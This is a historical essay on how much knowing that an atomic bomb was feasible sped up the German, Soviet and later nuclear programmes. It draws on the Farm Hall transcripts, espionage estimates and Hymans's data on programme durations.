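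The German estimate of three to five years from June 1942 was also reasonable. It would have meant a bomb between mid-1945 and mid-1947, and the Americans needed about three years with far greater resources. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, later said they had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war. The Germans thus believed that a bomb was feasible but not in time to use it, which made it a poor investment for a government at war even if success was eventually certain.

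Money alone did not rule out a German bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, compare the estimated 10 million marks Germany spent on its uranium project with the 2 billion it spent on the V-2 rocket. They judge that the American uranium plants were out of Germany's reach, because they cost about three times as much as the V-2 after adjusting for the size of the two economies. The American plutonium works cost only about half as much as the V-2. They conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had made a determined effort from about mid-1940, and even then it would have had little chance of success. Proof in 1942 that a bomb was feasible would have come too late for such an effort.

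Knowing that a rival had succeeded might still have changed the advice that Speer received. Heisenberg said in 1945 that the physicists would not have had "the moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men in the spring of 1942. Bagge said that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks and failed, the physicists would have been beheaded. That gave them good reason to be cautious, and a rival's success would have removed much of the risk.

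### Where each project got stuck

Ord maps the prerequisites for building a bomb. Every project needed the basic concepts, a major political commitment and at least one of two types of bomb, each with its own prerequisites. He grades the difficulty of each prerequisite partly by how long it took and how many states failed at it. The table lists some prerequisites that caused trouble during the war.

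| Prerequisite | Which states had trouble |
|---|---|
| Major political commitment | Only the United States achieved it. The other four reached a moderate level at best |
| Natural uranium | The Soviet Union and Japan were short of it |
| Recognising graphite as a good reactor material | Britain and Germany both measured it wrongly and rejected it |
| An efficient reactor layout | The Soviet Union and Germany worked with poor layouts, Germany until February 1945 |
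| Heavy water, the alternative to graphite | Germany relied on a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged |
| Separating uranium-235 | American, British and Soviet teams all failed with centrifuges. The United States succeeded with other methods, at a cost of about 60% of its budget |

Proof that a bomb worked would have directly helped governments commit to building one. Ord calls feasibility "a single bit of information" but counts it among the most important secrets, because governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or what it would cost.

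The mistake about graphite shows how route knowledge might have helped the Germans. The Americans told the British that their graphite measurement was wrong, but nobody told the Germans, who stayed with heavy water. If the Germans had learned that the first American reactor, started in December 1942, used graphite, they would have had a strong reason to repeat their own measurement. Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, but apparently nobody in the German programme noticed it.

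Ord is probably unfair to the Germans when he writes that they seem not to have considered a bomb using fast neutrons. Landsman and Bernstein both conclude that the Germans understood that a bomb would need fast neutrons, and Heisenberg said so in 1945.

### Farm Hall

In July 1945 the British took ten captured German scientists, including Heisenberg, Hahn and Weizsäcker, to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. They hid microphones in the rooms and recorded the scientists for six months. The prisoners believed they were ahead of the Allies in nuclear research.

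Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. Told that it had not, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some amateur had fooled the Americans. Hahn said he had not thought it would be possible for another twenty years. Weizsäcker reasoned that if a bomb was easy and the Allies knew it, they must also know that the Germans would soon work out how to make one.

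At nine o'clock they heard the official announcement and stopped doubting. They immediately began discussing how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, suggested huge numbers of mass spectrographs, which was close to the Americans' electromagnetic method. Karl Wirtz, another of the physicists, had already guessed diffusion, which the Americans had also used. The broadcast had also given them an idea of the scale. Heisenberg mentioned 180,000 workers, which Harteck said was a hundred times as many as they had had. So they had learned more than that the Americans had succeeded, but still nothing about how to build the plants.

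In *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), Bernstein and the historian David Cassidy use the transcripts to show that Heisenberg's estimates of the uranium-235 required varied widely. Early in the evening he said that 30 kilograms would not explode. When Hahn asked why he used to say 50 kilograms and now said 2 tons, Heisenberg replied that the answer might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms. Later that night, alone with Hahn, he calculated "about a ton" and admitted that he had "never worked it out" before because he had not believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that his own numbers give 13 tons and that his method was wrong. In a lecture to his fellow prisoners on 14 August, he used a sound method and got 16 kilograms.

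| Date | Source of the estimate | Material needed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | A pound or two |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 10 kg |
| November 1941 | Compton's committee | 2–100 kg |
| Early 1942 | German army report | 10–100 kg, possibly of plutonium |
| 6 August 1945, before 9 p.m. | Heisenberg | 50, 500 or 5,000 kg |
| 6 August 1945, late evening | Heisenberg | About a ton |
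| 14 August 1945 | Heisenberg | 16 kg |

### Did the news prompt the correction?

Heisenberg's estimate improved by a factor of about 60 in eight days. The news of Hiroshima apparently led him to solve the problem if he had misunderstood it throughout the war, but he learned nothing about the physics from it if he had already understood.

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg made the same mistake in 1940, believed for the rest of the war that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and so never recommended building one. Bernstein and Cassidy also think Heisenberg did not understand bomb physics in any depth. They see no convincing evidence that he did the correct calculation before August 1945, and they dismiss the idea that he was hiding what he knew from Hahn as absurd.

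Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, reject Rose's account. They argue that Rose misread a ratio in Heisenberg's wartime report, and that the report's equations for a reactor contained nearly everything Heisenberg needed to estimate the critical mass of a bomb. In their view, the figure of a ton came from a simplified picture he used to explain the bomb to Hahn, a chemist. This explanation fits less well with what Heisenberg said before nine o'clock, when other physicists were in the room and he admitted not knowing even the order of magnitude.

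Other evidence suggests that Heisenberg had earlier had a better estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed. Hahn remembered him saying 50 kilograms. In June 1942 an official asked him how big a bomb would be, and he reportedly compared it to a pineapple. Landsman finds it puzzling that such remarks conflict with the Farm Hall transcripts, and suspects that the Germans had a rough figure of unknown origin without the reasoning to support it.

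In 1993 the journalist Thomas Powers proposed instead that Heisenberg understood enough and deliberately discouraged the project to keep the bomb from Hitler. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, defends a milder version, in which Heisenberg refrained from calculating a precise critical mass and was relieved when the project proved impractical, because this spared him a moral decision.

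Powers's version is hard to reconcile with the February 1942 lecture where Heisenberg told officials about both possible explosives. An account by Max von Laue, a fellow prisoner who had taken no part in the project, also casts doubt on Powers's version. Von Laue wrote in 1959 that after Hiroshima, in conversations at Farm Hall, the scientists developed the story that they had never wanted a bomb. He added that he had heard nobody raise an ethical objection.

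Mark Walker, a leading historian of the German project, puts less weight on Heisenberg. He argues that officials and scientists decided a bomb could not be ready in time for the war, and that no conspiracy stopped it. Popp and his colleagues agree that the government never tried to build a bomb, but they dispute Walker's view that the scientists worked as hard as they could. They say nobody asked the scientists for an estimate like Frisch and Peierls's, and that the scientists never produced one.

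The transcripts cannot settle all of this. Ryan Dahn explains in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) that the British transcribed only what they thought important, and that nearly all of it survives only in English translation. The speakers were also frightened and defending their reputations. On 6 August, for example, Heisenberg recalled that someone from the Foreign Office had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, and he had said no with complete conviction. The next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that it was absolutely possible.

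Most plausibly, Heisenberg had the means to do the calculation for years but did not do it until he had a reason to. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, took Heisenberg's Farm Hall lecture as proof that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb and could have found the answer if he had tried. Frisch and Peierls had needed only a few days for the calculation in 1940, with no proof that a bomb was possible.

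The news also gave Heisenberg a way to check his answer. The Americans had dropped the bomb from an aircraft, and Bernstein and Cassidy note that 13 tons was 3 tons more than any bomber of the war could carry. A physicist who reached that figure in 1940 might have concluded that a bomb was impossible, but after Hiroshima he would have to conclude that he had made a mistake. Heisenberg may also have had other hints, since the prisoners read the newspapers eagerly from 7 August.

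The right figure would not have given Germany a bomb. According to Landsman, at the end of the war the project's scientists had no separated uranium-235 or plutonium, had not made the measurements that a bomb required, and had not quite got a reactor to work. Ord finds that all the scientific work in the American programme came to only about 8% of the cost, and that most of the money went on building and running the plants. Heisenberg's lecture took him about as far as Frisch and Peierls had got five years earlier.

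Farm Hall also could not show how much sooner a follower would finish, because the prisoners had no project to return to. They did discuss the Soviet Union, which had one. Heisenberg thought Soviet physicists could make a bomb too, and said there was "not much to it if you know the fission". Weizsäcker and Wirtz thought the Soviet physicists would need at least ten years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

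## How much time did the Soviet Union save, and through which kind of knowledge?

Weizsäcker and Wirtz guessed that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build an atomic bomb. General Groves made a similar estimate in September 1945, when he told the War Department that it would take seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

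By then Soviet physicists knew that the Americans had succeeded, but they also had reports from spies, an official American history of the project, and their own research going back to 1939. To find out how much the news of Hiroshima helped them, we have to separate its effect from the effects of these other sources.

### Was there a secret left to keep?

Shapin (2021) writes in *Loose Talk* that the destruction of Hiroshima gave away the biggest secret, "that such a thing was possible". Many physicists thought that little of importance remained hidden. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that two of them, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, believed almost any industrial nation could start making bombs in about five years. They thought it would not need to steal anything, because there was no essential secret to steal. President Truman had likewise told his secretary of state in September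 1945 that there was no "precious secret".

Winston Churchill agreed with Truman, but he thought the Americans, having given away know-what, still had know-how worth keeping to themselves. In November he told the House of Commons that this was "the practical production methods", which they had developed at enormous expense and which scientists or diplomats could not send over as formulas. Groves took much the same view. Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that physicists tended to think of the secret as the physics, which was not especially hard, while engineers like Groves thought of it as the industry and the logistics.

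Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, disputed the longer forecasts in a chapter for *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which he drafted in February 1946. He argued that the Americans had needed only two and a half years from the end of 1942 to build the bomb, and had not been certain of success. He saw no reason why another great nation should need twenty or thirty years "with the full knowledge that the thing has been done".

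Brodie expected other countries to be making bombs in quantity within five to ten years, and the certainty that a bomb could be built was only one of his reasons. He also argued that a country with fewer engineers could put all of them on one task, as Japan had done before the war to produce a superb torpedo. A naval officer had tried to impress an audience with the difficulty of the work by saying that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, had solved one problem only because one scientist misunderstood another. Brodie mocked him, replying that the United States could hardly base its security on the hope that foreign scientists would be unable to misunderstand each other.

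His comparison has a weakness. Doubt delayed the Americans mostly before the end of 1942. They spent the next two and a half years building plants and designing weapons, and a follower would have to do the same however sure it was of success. Certainty would mainly help it avoid a delay like the American one from 1939 to 1942.

### The forecasts and what they assumed

Groves gave three forecasts in three months. In September he allowed three years for the science, assuming efficient administration and help from German scientists, and five years of major effort for the industrial problems. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how far it gave up secrecy. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. In public he justified these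 figures by citing the state of the Soviet economy and his low opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists.

He also had a secret reason. The trust through which the Americans and British bought uranium controlled 97% of the world's known supply, and most people believed the metal was rare. According to Gordin, people with more access to secrets tended to make longer forecasts, and this secret helps to explain why. Groves also knew more than the other forecasters about Soviet spying, but he seems not to have allowed for it.

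| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | What the forecast relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 | Weak industry, and work in complete secrecy |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | About 1951 | Motive, talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium |
| Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric | 1946 | Perhaps 1949 | The quality of Soviet science, which he had seen on a visit in 1945 |
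| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 | Soviet science and industry, with American experience as a guide |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 | Shortage of uranium and equipment |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | American, British and Canadian experience |

Langmuir's forecast came closest, but with so many guesses in circulation, one of them was likely to be close. The forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb", so "five years" might be the time to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin observes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

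The CIA used the American timetable to estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes a June 1947 report which assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after starting that reactor. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the report called the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb.

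The first Soviet reactor had already started in December 1946, six months before the report. Counting 31 months from then gives July 1949, about a month before the actual test. So the American timetable fitted the Soviet project closely, and the analysts went wrong because they had the wrong date for the reactor.

Steury blames the timetable itself, which he says took no account of published information, espionage, captured German scientists or the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work. Despite these advantages, the Soviet Union was no faster than the United States in getting from its first reactor to its first bomb. Without them, the Soviet Union might have been slower, since it was poorer and damaged by war.

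The CIA's analysts had evidence that could have helped them date the reactor better. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. Calcium this pure could be used to make uranium metal, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. By January 1947 the plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Thirty tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts set this evidence aside because pre-war geological surveys showed too little Soviet uranium ore for that much metal.

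In July 1948 the CIA told Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. The agency raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could have by 1955, but kept mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first one. It repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that the error was only a "few months". He could say so only by counting from the earliest date in the estimate, not the most likely one.

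### What Moscow knew before Hiroshima

The Soviet bomb astonished many Americans in 1949 because they believed that the Soviet Union had started work only after the war. Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, read Soviet journals in the Library of Congress and showed that the work had started earlier. According to Time, they judged that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 had been as advanced as any other country's, and thought Americans should perhaps have wondered why the bomb took so long. However, a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books describes Soviet nuclear physics before the war as "not very strong".

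Soviet theorists had at least estimated how much material a bomb would need. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian, says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton put the figure at 10 kilograms in 1941. That was close to the MAUD Committee's figure. The two had started from a paper that Peierls had published openly, but they never published their own because Germany invaded in June 1941 and most nuclear research stopped.

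One of their colleagues, Georgii Flerov, wanted to start it again. He noticed that new papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals, and he concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that American physicists were taking the idea seriously, but he didn't have existence knowledge, because nobody yet knew that a bomb would work. The New York Review's reviewer is not sure that the letter would have changed anything by itself.

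Moscow already had better evidence than Flerov's. John Cairncross, one of the Soviet Union's Cambridge spies, had passed on the MAUD report, which arrived in October 1941. That same month, Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt and got permission to speed up research, but nobody in Moscow acted. Holloway gives two reasons. The German army was driving towards the city, and a weapon three years away could not stop it. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap because the information from the Cambridge spies seemed too good.

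Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after intelligence about German research had arrived by another route. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who became its scientific director, read the MAUD report later that year. He reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, though he doubted whether the country should attempt one during the war. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes his written assessment that the intelligence as a whole had let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem and had shown him new ways of solving it.

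The wartime project stayed small even though it had route knowledge and some know-how, and its director believed a bomb was feasible. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. In May 1945, with the war in Europe over, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

### From laboratory to crash programme

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. By Truman's account, Stalin said he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Britain's foreign secretary heard him only thank Truman, and Stalin's interpreter said that Stalin just nodded. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, who had reported that the first test would take place on 10 July, six days before it did, with a yield of 5 kilotons.

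On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee for the bomb and a directorate to manage the plants. He told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. Soviet officials began to call the bomb "Problem Number One" in their documents. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some capacity.

Nearly four years of stolen reports had led only to a laboratory project, but within two weeks of Hiroshima that project became the state's first priority. This contrast is the best evidence that the news of the bomb mattered. Part of the reason is that Hiroshima ended doubts about the reports. A KGB officer later wrote that Beria had suspected they were disinformation, meant to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future.

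The bombing also made a Soviet bomb more valuable. Three members of the Soviet delegation at Potsdam later recalled Stalin saying that the project had to speed up, because the Americans would otherwise use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement. Holloway argues that the American monopoly alarmed Stalin more than the weapon itself. The end of the war also freed people and money. All these changes came within about three months, so we can't tell from the timing of the decree how much each contributed.

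The news made the stolen documents more useful. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Beria did not trust the source, and copying an untested design would have been a gamble, but by mid-August the bomb had worked twice. Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

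| What the Soviet side had | When | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The MAUD report | October 1941 | Expert opinion that a bomb was feasible, with an untested route |
| The silence of American journals | By April 1942 | A sign that a rival was trying, but not that it had succeeded |
| Spies' reports on British and American research | 1942–45 | Route knowledge and know-how |
| Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb | June 1945 | Know-how, in the form of a design |
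| Truman's remark at Potsdam, then Hiroshima | July and August 1945 | Existence knowledge |
| The official American history of the project | August 1945 | Mainly route knowledge |
| German specialists | From 1945 | Know-how, in the form of skilled people |

### The Smyth Report

The official history is usually called the Smyth Report, after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), Groves released the history on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It explained how the project had organised its work, the physics of chain reactions and the main techniques for making bomb material. Shapin writes that officials thought its contents were already common knowledge among specialists, bound to come out soon, or inessential to a country that wanted a bomb. Even physicists who had worked on the American project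 learned from it what other teams had done. A Russian translation soon followed, and Soviet scientists read it avidly.

Brodie thought that the Smyth Report would spare a follower much of the American search, because a careful reader could work out which of the American methods for making bomb material gave the least trouble and ignore the others. He expected a follower to pick plutonium, which had taken only about a quarter of the American capital investment, and to reach a comparable output for less than half the American cost.

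The Soviet Union followed only half of this advice. It used plutonium for its first bomb, but Holloway says it also pursued every other path, as the Americans had, because it was in a hurry. Stalin told Kurchatov not to spare any expense. Knowing which route works saves money for a government that is willing to drop the alternatives, which Stalin was unwilling to do.

Kurchatov probably learned little from the Smyth Report, since he had been reading far more detailed secret documents for almost three years. It must have been more useful to his colleagues, because they could discuss a published book openly, while he could not show them the secret documents or even admit that they existed. During the war he had passed on what he learned by proposing promising lines of research in meetings and seminars. His colleagues did the work themselves and credited him with remarkable intuition.

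Secrecy and distrust also reduced the time that Fuchs's description saved. Khariton's group could not be sure that it was reliable, so they checked everything in it instead of simply building the design. Even so, checking a design is normally quicker than developing one.

### Uranium, plants and practice

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. It had barely prospected for the metal. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and one mine in Czechoslovakia, which could not produce much. American forces had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to become Soviet territory. On Groves's orders, American aircraft had also bombed the plant near Berlin that made uranium metal.

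They missed some of it. In the summer of 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a warehouse in a German town and shipped it home. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this had saved a year in building the first reactor. Some estimates credit Fuchs with saving about as much time, but this saving came from material rather than information. The oxide may have brought the first bomb forward by less than a year, because the large reactor that made the bomb's plutonium did not start until June 1948, and without the oxide the project might have made up some of the delay by then.

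The lasting supply of uranium came from large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which Soviet prospectors found only in 1946. Of the 600,000 people on the project in 1951, about 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and the remaining 100,000 or so worked in the laboratories, reactors and enrichment plants. Reports from Los Alamos could not have replaced the miners and builders, many of whom were prisoners.

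Gordin concludes that Groves correctly identified the obstacles that slowed the Soviet project most, which were a shortage of uranium, ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians. Groves went wrong because he judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances, but Stalin could strip factories from Eastern Europe, use forced labour and let an impoverished population go without. This helps to explain why the physicists' shorter forecasts were more accurate than his, even though he understood the industrial problem better.

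The missed deadlines show how little the information helped with construction. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947. He had the news of Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and Fuchs's description when the crash programme began, but still underestimated the job by about two years. Beria had to write to Stalin to explain the delay. The project had trouble making plutonium and had to shut down its first production reactor for a time. The CIA memorandum of July 1948 mentions that Soviet leaders had been "seriously disturbed" by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

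Enriched uranium shows the gap between route knowledge and know-how more clearly. From August 1945 anyone could read that the Americans had enriched uranium, and by which methods. The Soviet Union put great effort into doing the same but had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, about six years later. Holloway says that if highly enriched uranium had been available sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have used it.

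About 200 captured German specialists went to the Soviet Union, where they supplied some of the missing skill. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run the production of uranium metal in Germany, did the same for the Soviet project and was the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour after the 1949 test. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes the wider German contribution as controversial. Americans in the 1950s tended to exaggerate it because they believed the Russians could not have managed by themselves.

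### How much time did espionage save?

Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which would mean that the intelligence saved about one and a half to three years. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he bases this on the strength of Soviet physics. By 1941 Soviet researchers had made much progress in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. This knowledge helped them use the spies' reports, but it also meant they could have managed without them. He adds that they later developed a hydrogen bomb independently.

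Others have made similar estimates. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Dean knew what information Fuchs had access to, but he had no Soviet records showing how the Soviets used it. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates that all the spies together saved the Soviet Union about two years.

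The Soviet participants argued mostly about credit. When the history became public around 1990, some former intelligence officers claimed much of the achievement for themselves. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the idea that spies rather than physicists made the first Soviet bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) reports a lecture in which Khariton and Smirnov pointed to the nuclear research done before 1941. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway (1996) explains that the dispute became so bitter because it touched on whether Russian science could achieve things by itself or would always have to borrow from the West. Neither side's argument settles how many years were saved, since the physicists could have made the bomb themselves and still have finished two years sooner because of the spies.

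The first Soviet bomb of native design exploded on 24 September 1951, according to Reed and Kramish (1996), two years and a month after the copy. If the designers would have needed until then without Fuchs, his description saved about two years. But without the copy they might have finished their own design sooner, because the copy took up their time, or later, because they learned from building and testing it. So 1951 is a plausible date for a Soviet bomb without Fuchs, and it agrees with Holloway's date but does not prove him right.

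The saving also depends on what the project was waiting for. A bomb needs both a design and material, so the earliest possible test comes at the later of two dates:

T = max(date the design is ready, date the plutonium is ready)

Stealing a bomb design could save time only to the extent that the Soviet Union's own design would have been finished after the plutonium was ready. Suppose the plutonium was ready in the middle of 1949. If a Soviet design would have taken until the middle of 1951, the theft saved two years. If it would have taken until the end of 1949, the theft saved six months. If it would have been finished in 1948, the theft saved nothing, because the designers would have had to wait for plutonium anyway.

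Intelligence about plutonium production could have moved the other date. Shapin notes that Fuchs seems to have known little about production. He did supply facts about plutonium itself, which Soviet physicists could not measure because they had no samples. Holloway calls this information very important and completely new to them. It may have kept them from committing to an approach that would have failed, a mistake that could have taken far more time than the design work.

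Historians are still finding out what Moscow received. In 2019 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy in the American project, named Seborer. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports an associate's claim that he had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Klehr and Haynes were still waiting for files that would show what his work had been. Dean in 1950 and Holloway in his 1994 book made their estimates without knowing about him. If he only repeated what Fuchs had sent, those estimates need not change, and his reports may have helped mainly by confirming Fuchs's.

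### Why the four years do not measure the value of the news

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, but its project had started earlier. Stalin ordered the research in 1942, almost seven years before the test, and Kurchatov had been working on a reactor design since 1943. A follower that started from nothing in 1945 would still have had all this early work to do, so the four years don't measure how long it would have needed once it knew that a bomb was possible.

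It is equally misleading to attribute the four years to spying alone. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons from the nuclear arms race for AI, says that the Soviets could catch up in four years only because of immense espionage. That is true if Holloway is right that they would have taken six or seven years without the spies. But they also would not have finished in four years without the German uranium or Stalin's decision to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. The time saved by each of these factors can therefore add up to more than the four-year lag.

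To see where the news had its effect, it helps to separate the delay before committing, the search for a design and the building. The Soviet Union committed two weeks after Hiroshima. The search for a first design was also short, because the project had an American design that was known to have worked. Nearly all of the four years went on building, including mines, reactors and the plants that extracted the plutonium. The Americans had taken just under three years from full commitment in September 1942 to their first test. The Soviet crash programme had much better information but a far poorer country to draw on, and it took a year longer.

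So any time the Soviet Union saved by knowing that an atomic bomb was possible must have come mostly from committing to a crash programme sooner. The amount depends on when Stalin would otherwise have launched one, and the modest request of May 1945 suggests that he was in no hurry. If he would otherwise have kept the project at laboratory scale for another three years, the news saved close to three years.

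Other evidence suggests that the Soviet Union saved less time. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, and after 1945 he invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for it. A government with those plans might well have expanded its bomb project within a year or two of the war's end. Its spies would also have kept sending reports, and Beria could not have dismissed them forever once the Americans had tested a bomb, even in secret. In that case, the news from Hiroshima mainly brought forward a decision that Stalin would have made anyway.

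## Did later nuclear programmes, which all knew success was possible, move faster?

Programmes to build a fission bomb that began after August 1945 were slower than the American one, even though every government that started one knew that such a bomb would work. These governments could also read the Smyth Report, and had more published physics to draw on each decade. Their slower progress suggests that a follower needed much more than certainty and open information.

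In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 states that decided to build a bomb, leaving out those that only explored the idea. He measures each programme from the leaders' decision to the first successful test, to the first usable weapons if the state had not tested, or to the point when the state gave up. Ten of the 17 succeeded.

| State | Decision | First success | Years |
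|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Test, July 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Test, August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | Test, October 1952 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Test, February 1960 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Test, October 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Untested weapons | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Test, May 1974 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Untested weapons | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Weapons, with no confirmed test | 5 |
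| North Korea | 1980 | Test, May 2009 | 29 |

The last column is the difference between two calendar years, so France's figure is six years, although its prime minister made the decision on 26 December 1954, only five years and seven weeks before the test. Israel's figure is open to argument because historians often date its first weapons to 1967, which would make the figure nine years.

The seven projects that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average. Six states gave up: Syria after 6 years, South Korea after 8, Iraq after 9, Brazil after 12, Yugoslavia after 13 and Libya after 33. Iran's project, which Hymans dates from 1985, was still unfinished when he wrote.

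The failures are stronger evidence than the 17-year average. If the six failures had been spread at random among the 16 projects with a known outcome, all six would have been in the later group only about 1% of the time. The average comes from three projects that took 5, 18 and 29 years, and the fastest, South Africa's, took less time than Britain's.

The comparison also depends on which projects count. Hymans took most of his list from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, who had classed Yugoslavia's project as only exploration. He suspects they did so because it failed, and he restored it to the list. If they treated earlier failures the same way, the early record looks better than it was. Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland are missing from the list. But Hymans says other researchers' lists show the same trends.

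### What the count leaves out

Hymans starts counting only when a government commits itself, which leaves out the delay before commitment, and knowing that a bomb is possible mainly shortens that delay. The count also leaves out about three years of earlier government research in both the American and the Soviet case.

Once they had decided to build a bomb, later governments were no faster than the Americans, even though they knew it was possible and the Americans had started without being certain. The figures don't show whether Hiroshima led those governments to decide sooner.

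Hiroshima may even have raised the average time a nuclear programme took. Before anyone knew that a bomb would work, only a rich state with strong physics had much reason to try. Afterwards, a state with little industry might think the project worth starting, and such a state would tend to take longer and fail more often. The average could therefore have risen even if the news helped each of these states.

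### Hymans's explanation and its rivals

Experts had expected bombs to become easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that in 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find them difficult to build. As late as 2009, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American weapons programme, wrote that any well-industrialised society with the money, talent and determination could build one in less than three years.

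Hymans thinks they overlooked management. In his account, bomb projects go well when the scientists and engineers control their own work and believe in the goal. Where institutions are strong and rule-bound, leaders usually don't interfere. In what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a ruler's personal power counts for more than rules, leaders can easily interfere, and those who want the bomb most interfere most. Most of the early projects were in states with strong institutions, and most of the later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

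In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans gives Iraq as the typical failure. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Libya did no better with bought know-how. It acquired a complete enrichment plant kit and weapon blueprints from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates.

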